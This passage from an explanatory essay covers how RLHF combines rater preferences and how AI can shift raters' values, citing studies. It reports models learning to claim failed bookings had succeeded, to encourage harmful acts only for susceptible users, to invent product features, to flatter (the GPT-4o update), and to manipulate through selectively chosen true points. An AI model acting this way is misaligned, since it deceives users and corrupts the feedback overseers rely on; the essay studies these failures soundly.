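$$\frac{k}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-k}}{1 - e^{-k}}$$

This is about 5 when $k$ is 10. For large $k$, the worst case for standard RLHF is at least twice as bad, and it can grow exponentially with $k$ when developers require the model to stay close to its starting point. The researchers constructed these worst cases, so they don't show how much people usually lose.

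*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a more ordinary example about the length of summaries, with three groups of equal size.

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average, but it gets the highest score because it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others. The model therefore learns to write summaries that nobody likes very much.

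Shirali and colleagues also tested how much results depend on which options people compare. They used 1,519 questions from US opinion surveys and estimated how strongly different political groups favoured each option. Varying how often each option appeared in comparisons changed the Borda ranking of the options for 306 questions (20%) and the top-ranked option for 136. More data wouldn't fix this, because the calculation already assumed unlimited data.

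Developers could try to avoid such losses by finding out which groups their raters belong to, but this takes more than one choice between two answers from each rater, as Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) show in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. Suppose half the raters score an answer 2 points higher for each step from short to medium to long, and the other half score it 2 points lower. The votes then split evenly in every comparison, just as they would if nobody cared about length.

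Asking each rater to pick the best of three answers would reveal the difference. Hardly anyone in either half likes the medium-length answer best, so people would pick it only 12% of the time, compared with 33% if length didn't matter. Chidambaram and colleagues show that such choices are enough to recover the whole range of preferences if there are enough raters, the answers are varied, and each person's score is a weighted sum of known features.

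### When information helps a group

More information can reveal that raters agreed only by accident. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this problem spurious unanimity in a 2016 paper. Suppose two raters both prefer a summary that recommends building a tram line. One owns a house and expects the tram to raise house prices, while the other hopes to buy a house and expects the tram to lower them, so at most one of them is right.

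If an assistant found out what would happen to prices, one rater would probably change sides, and the vote would go from unanimous to split. The split vote is better evidence of what the raters want. Without the assistant, the reward model would learn that everyone favours the tram. Mongin's point also weakens Arrow's unanimity condition, since a group has little reason to honour an agreement that depends on someone's factual mistake.

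Discussion can also make cycles less likely without making people agree. In the noisy neighbour example, the three answers run from gentle (talk) to firm (call the landlord), with the note in between. Rater 1 likes the gentlest answer best and the firmest least, and Rater 2 likes the note best. Their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each has a favourite point on this scale and likes answers less the further they are from it in either direction. Rater 3's preferences are not single-peaked, because Rater 3 prefers both ends to the middle.

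Suppose that, after a discussion, Rater 3 still likes calling the landlord best but now prefers the note to talking. The note then beats each of the other answers by two votes to one, and the cycle is gone, although the raters still have three different favourites. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting never produces a cycle when everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same line, meaning that the options can be put in one order where each person likes an option less the further it is to either side of their favourite. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option.

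Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested the idea with data from Deliberative Polls, in which ordinary people read balanced briefings, question experts and discuss an issue in small groups. They reported in 2013 that participants' preferences were closer to single-peaked afterwards. The change was larger on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. It didn't depend on people agreeing more about what to do. Because participants learned facts and talked to each other, it's hard to say which mattered more.

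Ratings of AI answers may benefit less, because answers differ in length, tone, accuracy and caution. When people care about several qualities, their preferences often can't be ordered along a single line. Cycles can then return even if each person has a clear ideal answer and likes other answers less the further they are from it.

### Other ways to combine preferences

Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, does not use a single score. Developers train a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then have two language models compete to produce the preferred answer, each learning a way of answering that does well against any opponent. In the noisy neighbour example, the best strategy is to give each answer a third of the time, because any fixed answer would lose to another by two votes to one.

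Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee in their one-comparison setting. But the people who like B get no help from it. Liu and colleagues present the method as a way to preserve minority preferences, and they prove that, when there are no ties, it mixes answers only if no answer beats all the others by a majority. Since A beats B, the model always gives A.

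Other researchers keep a reward model but let it represent cycles. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give each answer a list of numbers instead of one score. In the simplest version, each answer is a point on a circle and beats any answer less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. Three evenly spaced answers then form a cycle in which each beats the next about 70% of the time. Zhang and colleagues report that their model predicted cyclic preferences with near-perfect accuracy, while a Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing.

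Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that complicated cycles can leave such a model unable to represent an answer that beats all others. To solve this, they add an ordinary score back in, which in one case improved results on a test of reward models by 1.23 percentage points. These models predict votes more accurately, but developers still need a rule, such as Nash learning, for choosing an answer when the votes form a cycle.

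Siththaranjan and colleagues instead predict a range of scores for each answer. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels to show which was which. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot. Judging each answer by the bottom of its range (the 1st percentile) cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. This caution makes sense if a low score means danger, but it would also favour A over B even if 95% of people loved B, because B is worthless to some people.

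The model could give raters in the minority a share of the answers by imitating a randomly chosen rater each time. If 60% of raters preferred answer A and 40% preferred B, it would give A 60% of the time and B the rest. Two people who asked the same question might then get different answers, which is fine for jokes but bad for medical advice. The model would also help with a crime 2% of the time if 2% of raters wanted it to.

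Personalization does best in this example, because people who like B get B and everyone else gets A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares this to replacing a single-winner election with a multi-winner one. Chidambaram and colleagues sort raters into groups by their choices and train a model for each group. If the developers don't know a user's group, they train a compromise model that minimizes the worst-off group's loss. In this example, people who like B lose 9 if they get A, and everyone else loses 1 if they get B. Giving B 90% of the time makes the average loss 0.9 for both groups, and any other mix would increase it for one of them.

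| How the model chooses | Answers given | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF with a very weak penalty | A | 1 |
| Nash learning without a penalty | A | 1 |
| Bottom of each answer's range | A | 1 |
| Imitate a random rater | B 40% of the time | 2.2 |
| Smallest loss for the worst-off group | B 90% of the time | 3.7 |
| Highest average | B | 4 |
| Personalization | B to the 40% who like it | 4.6 |

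The last three rows require more information than ordinary ratings provide. To find the highest average, developers need to know how strongly people feel. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons can't reveal which answer has the highest average value, but votes from every group on the same pair can. Oddly, the useful votes are the unanimous ones. If B leads A by $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ for three groups, the odds that all three choose B rather than all three choosing A are

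$$e^{d_1 + d_2 + d_3}$$

The exponent is the total lead, which is three times the average lead. In a test with three simulated groups that preferred different lengths, training on unanimous votes raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%.

Scores inferred from people's choices can be used to compare how much they care only if everyone's choices are equally noisy for the same difference in value. Otherwise, a decisive person who always picks B will seem to care about it more than a hesitant person who picks it 70% of the time, even if B matters more to the hesitant one. Developers who make this comparison are counting decisiveness as strength of feeling.

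They also have to decide whose ratings to collect. If B's fans made up 60% of the raters instead of 40%, standard RLHF would choose B even if nobody had changed their mind. The college chatbot's ratings come from its customers, so students who can't afford it have no say. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of how to combine preferences a social and policy question, and note that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people extra weight.

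Personalization avoids much of this, but not when an answer affects someone else, such as the neighbour whose landlord gets the call.

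## What if the AI changes what raters value?

Raters read thousands of AI answers, often with an AI assistant's help, and may want different things afterwards. Yet every method of combining ratings takes their preferences as given.

An assistant could deceive the tram rater into preferring Summary A, for example by claiming that the report attaches no conditions to the twelve-year payback. Anyone can undo that by showing the rater the conditions on page 271. Or the assistant could spend six months accurately pointing out every clumsy sentence in the summaries the rater sees. The rater might gradually come to care more about prose than about omissions, and pick A even after reading page 271.

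More facts about the tram wouldn't change this choice, because the rater isn't wrong about the tram. But the choice might change if the rater learned that the assistant had commented on style far more than on substance. Some raters would then distrust their new taste and drop it, while others would say that they had learned to appreciate good writing.

This complicates the idea of a fully informed rater, whose values are supposed to stay the same. If the rater's values differ before and after working with the assistant, there are two possible fully informed raters, and they may choose different summaries.

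### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) modeled this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes one fixed reward function. In their model, the person's reward function can change, including in response to the AI's actions.

In their main example, an AI repeatedly chooses whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist. If it doesn't, he returns to his ordinary self. Each version of Bob scores the AI's actions differently:

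| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist Bob | −100 | 100 |

An obvious goal is to satisfy Bob at each moment, so that whichever Bob exists when the AI acts scores the action. If $\theta_t$ stands for Bob's state of mind at step $t$ and $a_t$ for the AI's action, the total over $n$ steps is:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} R_{\theta_t}(a_t)$$

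Doing nothing earns 10 per step. Showing Bob conspiracy theories earns −100 at the first step, because he hates them, and 100 at every later step, because by then he loves them. Over two steps, doing nothing earns more (20 versus 0), but showing him the theories earns more over three steps (100 versus 30) and over ten (800 versus 100). An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert Bob, even though he would have objected at the start.

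Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for permanent changes in what a person values. If the person would give higher average scores after such a change than the AI could ever earn without it, an AI that maximises satisfaction at each moment and plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

Planning less far ahead removes some of these incentives but creates others. In another of their examples, clickbait pleases a user today but leaves them disillusioned with the service tomorrow, so an AI that looks only one step ahead will choose it.

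Having the AI serve Bob's initial values, $\theta_0$ instead of $\theta_t$, keeps ordinary Bob safe. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his values, it will keep feeding him conspiracy theories, and if he stops believing them, it will try to convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, and they think training against a reward model fitted in advance could cause it. For example, a therapy chatbot might learn a patient's preferences on the first day, when the patient still approves of some unhealthy habits of thought, and go on encouraging those habits even if the patient would otherwise have come to question them. Collecting new ratings later might not help, because the patient might ask for more of the same.

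Holding the AI to a person's initial values doesn't stop it from changing those values. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

Standard RLHF may come closest to using the values a person ends up with, because a rater judges an answer after reading it. Suppose someone asks whether to lend money to a brother, and the AI first persuades them that family obligations are overrated, then advises them to refuse. They will rate that advice using the values the AI has just talked them into. In Bob's case, scoring by final values rewards the AI for changing him even in a single step. The AI shows him a conspiracy theory, his values change, and he gives it 100 instead of the 10 he would have given before.

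### Why none of the eight objectives works

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could pursue when values change. They also give the example of Diana, whose scores are exactly the same as Bob's. She is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now, but once she has more energy she will want the AI to nudge her, even when she is tired.

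| What the AI maximises | Bob or Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment | Changes them | Leaves him alone |
| Satisfaction by their final values | Changes them | Pushes him into poetry, then stops at the last step |
| Satisfaction by their initial values | Leaves them alone, unless they start out changed | Pushes him into poetry |
| Satisfaction by the values they would have had without the AI | Leaves them alone | Pushes him into poetry |
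| Satisfaction at each moment, without altering how their values develop | Leaves them alone | Leaves him alone |
| Satisfaction at the next step only | Leaves them alone, unless they start out changed | Pushes him into poetry |
| Satisfaction by one set of values that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Improvements that no version of the person would consider worse than having no AI | Leaves them alone | Leaves him alone |

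Only two of the objectives never produce an unwanted change in these examples. One forbids the AI to alter how a person's values develop, and the other gives every possible version of the person a veto. But both make the AI do nothing in all three cases, so Diana stays on the sofa. Under either objective, a therapy chatbot could hardly do its job.

Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. No rule based only on the scores can do both, because the scores are identical. Designers could treat the two cases differently by hand, but an AI that talks to millions of people will meet cases that nobody has sorted in advance.

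Comparing the strength of Bob's feelings before and after his conversion would require a common scale, just as comparing two raters' feelings would. Without one, a defender of moment-by-moment satisfaction might say that Bob should score becoming a conspiracy theorist at −10,000 if he finds it so terrible. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores to make the conversion worthwhile again, and so on without end.

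Diana is a clearer example of a change in values than Bob. She can know everything about exercise and her own moods, and still want different things depending on how tired she is. Conspiracy theories are mostly false, so a fully informed Bob wouldn't believe them, and much of the harm to him comes from lacking information. The model puts beliefs, moods and preferences together in one state of mind because current methods for learning rewards can't separate them, but Carroll and colleagues agree that a change of belief alone probably shouldn't count as a change in the reward function.

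These examples are all tiny, and the researchers chose the numbers. The examples prove that each objective can fail, but they can't show how often an AI would find such opportunities or how easily it could change what real people value.

### What an AI learns from users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model learns to find such opportunities during training. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. The model talked to users simulated by other language models, and the researchers then trained it on those users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They repeated this process several times.

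In one setting, the model tried to book a trip and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked for support in doing something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated the model highly if it encouraged them. The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

In a further experiment, only 2% of the users in the second setting rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving almost everyone else sensible advice. This makes the behaviour hard to detect. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, models trained this way often scored no worse than before.

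Adding ordinary safety examples did little to prevent the problem, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the model began talking users out of the trip instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

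The false booking is plain deception, and an assistant with access to the booking system could expose it. The users who wanted encouragement already had the desires the model exploited, so it didn't need to change their values. A third setting comes closer to changing users' values. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more of them would go ahead, enjoy it and give better ratings. But Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, and simulated users can't show whether real people's values would change. The experiment does show that a model will learn to exploit a weakness in the people giving feedback even if few of them have it.

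Paid raters are harder to target. A model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tactics that work on raters in general. That protection weakens when raters chat with the model before rating it, because they may reveal something about themselves.

### Five minutes with a chatbot

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong judged eight mildly immoral acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. For each act, participants rated how immoral it was from 1 to 9, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the act again. For four acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating without saying so. For the other four, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether cats are better than dogs. Two weeks later,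 47 participants rated all eight acts again.

The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was 5, it chose between the two at random.

| | Before | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

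The immediate effect looks real, but some of the lasting shift towards leniency might have happened without any persuasion. The chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people rate something again. Teng and colleagues checked for this by looking separately at the high and low ratings of acts that participants hadn't discussed. Those ratings didn't change noticeably during the five minutes, but the high ones had fallen two weeks later.

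Thinking about an act for five minutes might also make people more moderate, whoever they talk to. A chatbot that discussed the same acts without taking a side would have been a better comparison than one that talked about cats.

Participants found the persuasive and unrelated chats about equally convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that people didn't notice the influence. That is weak evidence, because someone can notice an attempt at persuasion and still find it convincing.

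The chatbot's method of persuasion is the detail most relevant to assisted rating. It was instructed to be respectful, admit uncertainty and never ask for a different rating. To make someone stricter, it raised matters such as lasting harm or people the participant had overlooked, and to make someone more lenient, matters such as pressure on the wrongdoer or the chance to put things right. A good critique works in much the same way, but this chatbot chose its points to push people in a particular direction.

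So the participants may have learned something without changing their values. Someone who hears only why a manager might favour a relative has an incomplete picture, and hearing the other side might reverse the effect. Participants' views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed much less consistently, which is also evidence against a deep change in values, although the chatbot's instructions didn't target those views.

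### How users rate conversations that may mislead them

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar effects in ordinary use. They had AI models check 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for the risk that a user would come to believe something false, make a value judgment that wasn't really their own, or act against their own values. Some of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

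The researchers illustrate the difference with a plan to clear a forest. An AI might give someone the false belief that the forest is only scrubland. Or the person might know what the forest is but give in to pressure from the AI to put economic needs ahead of nature. The researchers call the resulting judgment inauthentic if it doesn't reflect the person's deeper and more lasting principles.

Transcripts don't show those principles, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. For value judgments, they looked for users who let the AI decide moral questions, for instance by repeatedly asking whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was abusive. Severe cases of each danger occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, occurring in about 8% of them.

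The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm were rated thumbs-up more often than average. So were those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, probably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. But users gave a thumbs-up less often than average when there were signs that they had judged or acted against their own values. Some of them had sent messages the AI wrote for them and then said the words weren't really theirs.

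The findings don't establish that people like being influenced until they notice it. The researchers often identified the cases where users noticed by looking for expressions of regret, and people who express regret will naturally give lower ratings. They also compared different conversations instead of following the same users over time. Some users may like handing over decisions and never regret it. In the main sample, the researchers found no clear case of a distorted value judgment, but they would have detected one only if the user had recognised it and said so in the same conversation.

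Still, a developer who trained on those thumbs-up ratings would reward many of the conversations that worried the researchers. Reward models trained with more care may be less of a problem. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, using 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering ones. Choosing the answer it scored highest out of as many as 32 did not much change how often the answers were disempowering.

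### When help changes the ratings

Assistants for raters can have this kind of influence too. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara had 410 people label quotations from community discussions in New York and Boston with themes such as vaccine hesitancy or street violence. Several labels could reasonably fit a quotation. Some people worked alone, while others saw AI-suggested labels they could accept or ignore.

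On the New York quotations, a majority of unassisted people chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 would have suggested. When people saw the suggestions, that figure rose to between 81% and 87%, even when the screen said they came from an AI. People who saw suggestions felt more confident but weren't faster. They averaged 66 to 79 seconds per quotation, compared with 54 for people working alone, although some of the assisted group's time went on an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

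The suggestions also changed what the labels appeared to show about the community. People found four quotations in which someone based a decision about vaccination on data when they worked without suggestions, and 19 when they had them. GPT-4 also seemed much better at the task when Schroeder and colleagues graded it against labels it had influenced. Its average score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect.

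People did about as well on simple check questions with or without suggestions, so they were still paying attention. Perhaps GPT-4's suggestions included themes they had missed, in which case the new labels are better. Or perhaps people took their understanding of each label from the suggestions. Without an answer key, it's hard to tell which happened, because both would make people more confident and bring their labels closer together.

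Showing raters the evidence without the AI's verdict partly remedies the over-reliance seen in fact-checking, but it may not work as well for value judgments. The chatbot in Hong Kong never told participants what rating to give, yet it could influence them just through which considerations it mentioned.

Amplification could also hide the change. Suppose a rater gives financial risk 50% of the weight when judging summaries, while the assistant's critiques imply a weight of 80%. In each round, the rater's weight moves a tenth of the way towards the assistant's, and training on the new ratings then moves the assistant's weight halfway towards the rater's. Both weights settle at about 55%. A developer who checked only whether the assistant matched the rater would see a complete success and wouldn't know that the rater had started at 50%.

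Developers could detect whether the AI has changed raters' values by comparing them with a group of similar raters who work without the assistant. Carroll and colleagues define influence similarly, as a difference from how a person's values would have developed if the AI had done nothing. The comparison would show that the assisted raters' values had changed, but not whether the change was bad.

### Learning or manipulation?

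Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, described this problem in "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety" (2018). Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike the ones they learned from, and Dai suggested that human values may do the same. An AI that sincerely tries to find out what people like most could instead find whatever makes their judgment fail. It might produce a wrong but extremely persuasive moral argument when a person asks for one.

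Dai also worried that people would use AI to change other people's values on purpose, and thought that attackers would have the advantage. An attacker can easily check whether the target has accepted the new values, and can train an AI to get better at changing people's values. A defender needs an AI that can distinguish manipulation from useful discussion, and it's unclear how to define the difference.

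A natural objection is that people change their values all the time, often for the better. Someone may care more about animals after working on a farm, or become less harsh towards addicts after meeting a few. Teachers and therapists change people's values deliberately. If every such change counted as corruption, the safest assistant would be one that never told people anything that might change their values.

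Approval after the fact doesn't separate good changes from bad ones, since Bob, now a conspiracy theorist, approves of his conversion. Approval beforehand doesn't either, because Diana would refuse the nudge when she is tired, and a bigot might refuse to meet the people who would change his mind. Requiring approval both before and after rules out most of what teachers and therapists do.

It seems more promising to look at how the change came about. An assistant that lies has clearly failed, but true statements can also mislead if the assistant chooses them for their effect. Suppose an assistant mentions the harm an act could do only when it is trying to get a stricter rating. A good teacher would also mention that harm to someone who was already too strict, because it is just as relevant to them. By this test, the Hong Kong chatbot was manipulating people, even if everything it told them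 was true.

If an influence stops working once people know about it, they probably wouldn't endorse it. But an influence that keeps working isn't necessarily one they would endorse. Schroeder and colleagues told some people that the suggestions came from an AI, and those people still followed them. People learn little about how the suggestions lean from a note saying "from AI", and they can find an influence hard to resist even when they know about it.

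Debate should help against one-sided selection, because the opposing AI has a reason to bring up what the first left out. But debate can't correct a bias that both AIs share. If costs are easier to prove than beauty, both AIs may argue mainly about costs, and a judge who hears hundreds of such debates may start to think that costs matter most.

Developers could test whether an AI changes raters' standards by randomly assigning similar raters to two assistants, one that tends to raise risks and one that tends to raise benefits. After a month, the two groups would probably rate the same answers differently. The developers could then show everyone the points both assistants had made and ask for new ratings. If the groups now agreed, they had mostly been missing each other's information. If they still disagreed, some raters might just be defending their earlier answers, but others would now be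 judging by different standards. More information wouldn't make those raters agree, and the developers would have to decide which group's ratings to use.

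## What if raters answer the wrong question correctly?

Raters who are consistent, well informed and free of any AI's influence can still push training in the wrong direction, because someone else decides what to ask them. A goal is misspecified if the question or criterion differs from what the designers or the people affected care about, however well raters apply it.

Developers may ask raters which reply a user would like right away when they want to know which would help the user in the long run. Suppose a student asks a chatbot to look over a scholarship essay that is due tomorrow. One reply praises the essay, and the other points out that it never addresses the set topic. If developers ask which reply the student would be happier to receive tonight, raters will correctly choose the praise. But a student who needs the money would be better off with the criticism.

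Developers may also ask raters only about the user's wishes and leave out effects on other people. For example, a landlord wants a letter that will get a tenant to move out by the end of the month. One draft mentions the tenant's legal right to stay until spring, and the other leaves it out. If developers ask which draft does more of what the user wanted, raters who answer correctly will choose the one that leaves out the tenant's rights.

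A written criterion may not serve its purpose. Developers who want readers to be able to check an answer might tell raters to prefer the answer with more sources. Raters who follow this instruction will prefer an answer with twelve loosely related links to one that quotes the single page that answers the question.

Even if an assistant told the raters how the scholarship committee marks essays, what tenancy law requires and what is on all twelve linked pages, the correct answers to the developers' questions would stay the same. Developers could instead ask which response is better overall, but then each rater would have to decide how much weight to give the tenant's interests.

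### What happens to the qualities nobody listed

When a criterion leaves out a quality, an AI has a reason to damage that quality if doing so frees up resources for something that earns a reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes, and the AI's objective includes only some of these attributes.

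They first prove that if the AI settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the AI could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on a listed attribute and get a higher score, so it would not have settled yet.

One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of these four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

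Suppose that revenue and engagement both start at 1, that diversity and well-being both start at 7, and that nothing can fall below 0. If the system treats the two listed attributes equally, and the two omitted ones as well, it passes through these states:

| | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score the system maximises | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
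| Best state | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the score and the total value rise together, so a designer who checked early would see no problem. Between the last two states, the system gives up a combined 2 points of diversity and well-being to raise the score by 0.14 points.

The damage is limited here because diversity can't fall below zero. The paper's main theorem covers cases where the damage can grow without limit. It requires two conditions. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or very bad, which typically happens when each further gain in an attribute is worth less than the one before. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Under these conditions, an AI optimizing any fixed objective that leaves something out eventually makes the person worse off,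 whatever algorithm it uses.

For example, suppose developers reward friendliness and forget candour, and each unit of friendliness gained reduces candour by one unit. The first unit of friendliness adds 1 to an answer's value, the second adds 1/2, the third 1/4 and so on. Losing the first unit of candour subtracts 2, the second 4, the third 8 and so on. After ten units, the gains total just under 2 and the losses total 2,046. If candour could fall by only one unit, the net loss would be 1.

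Giving raters more information wouldn't help if they used it only to measure friendliness more accurately. But the theorem has less force for RLHF than these numbers suggest. It applies only when improving one quality means giving up some of another, and a model that learns to check its arithmetic may become more accurate without losing anything. It also describes an AI that optimises without limit, whereas developers penalise the model for drifting from its starting point and eventually stop training. The theorem is a reason to expect trouble from long training on a narrow criterion, but developers can't use it to predict how soon the trouble will start.

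Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two remedies. The first is for the AI to hold every omitted attribute steady, so that any gain in the listed ones is a real gain. This is hard when nobody has a complete list of the omitted attributes. The second is for the person to keep revising the objective. At the start of the recommendation example, a little attention adds seven times as much value when given to revenue as when given to diversity, so rewarding revenue makes sense. Once all four attributes reach 5, no shift helps, and beyond that point the designers should reward diversity instead.

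In the model, revising the objective is sure to help only if the AI doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. An AI that might destroy a lot of well-being for a little revenue is safe only if the person switches it off immediately. Both responses depend on someone noticing that well-being is falling.

### The ChatGPT update that people liked

OpenAI missed something similar in April 2025. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

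OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

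The company's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged flattery. But training optimised for a mix of reward signals, and the new mix favoured agreeable answers more than the document did.

The tests before launch didn't reveal this. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of the ones OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured flattery. In a small trial, users seemed to like the update. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so users were answering the same question that the new reward signal was based on, and their answers could hardly show that it was a poor question. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI launched the update on the strength of the users' response, and later called that decision wrong.

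Some of the users' approval probably came from a lack of information. A person who learns that a chatbot praises everyone's business plan will think less of its praise. Others may have known that they were getting encouragement and wanted it. OpenAI's account doesn't separate these two reasons for approval, or show how much the thumbs-up signal contributed compared with the other changes.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It later added tests for flattery to its launch process and committed to treating problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period comes closer to measuring benefit, but it still wouldn't catch a chatbot that makes people satisfied by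 changing what they value.

### When raters see how things turned out

The simplest way to measure later benefit is to ask people later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a training method based on this idea.

In Liang and colleagues' main setting, a chatbot helps people shop. A customer needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and must choose among three products or buy nothing. The chatbot can see the full specifications, but the customer has to ask about them. Buying a product without the feature scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. Buying a product with the feature scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when the cheapest suitable television costs $800 scores 0.8.

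Some chatbots learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation, when the customer is still guessing how the purchase will turn out. The chatbot can influence that guess, and one of them learned to say that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. Other chatbots learned from ratings given after a simulated outcome, such as the customer finding out that the television lacked the feature. The simulator doesn't base the outcome on the chatbot's claims, so a rosy description doesn't raise the rating. Errors in the simulator don't reward lying either, because the chatbot's answers can't change those errors.

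Liang and colleagues then tested one chatbot of each kind on 200 people, who rated it from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on buyers returning the product | 64% | 23% |

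Customers of the first chatbot did worse on average than if they had bought nothing, yet until they found out, they rated it as highly as the second. A developer who collected only the immediate ratings would have seen no difference between the two. But people only tested the finished chatbots. An AI standing in for customers supplied the ratings used in training, so the experiment doesn't show how much training on real people's ratings would have led the chatbot to lie.

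By the definition used here, most of the problem was an information gap. The customers had wanted 8K resolution all along, and they lowered their ratings when they were shown the missing fact. So some apparent conflicts between approval and benefit arise because raters don't know what will happen later, and developers can reduce these conflicts without changing anyone's values or rewriting the question.

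This worked because the customers were rating their satisfaction with the service, and a useless television affects that. Hindsight can't help when the question excludes the consequences. A rater who knows that the student will lose the scholarship should still say that praise would make the student happier tonight. In the landlord's case, hindsight might make things worse. If the tenant leaves without a fight, the landlord will be more pleased with the misleading letter a month later than on the day the chatbot wrote it.

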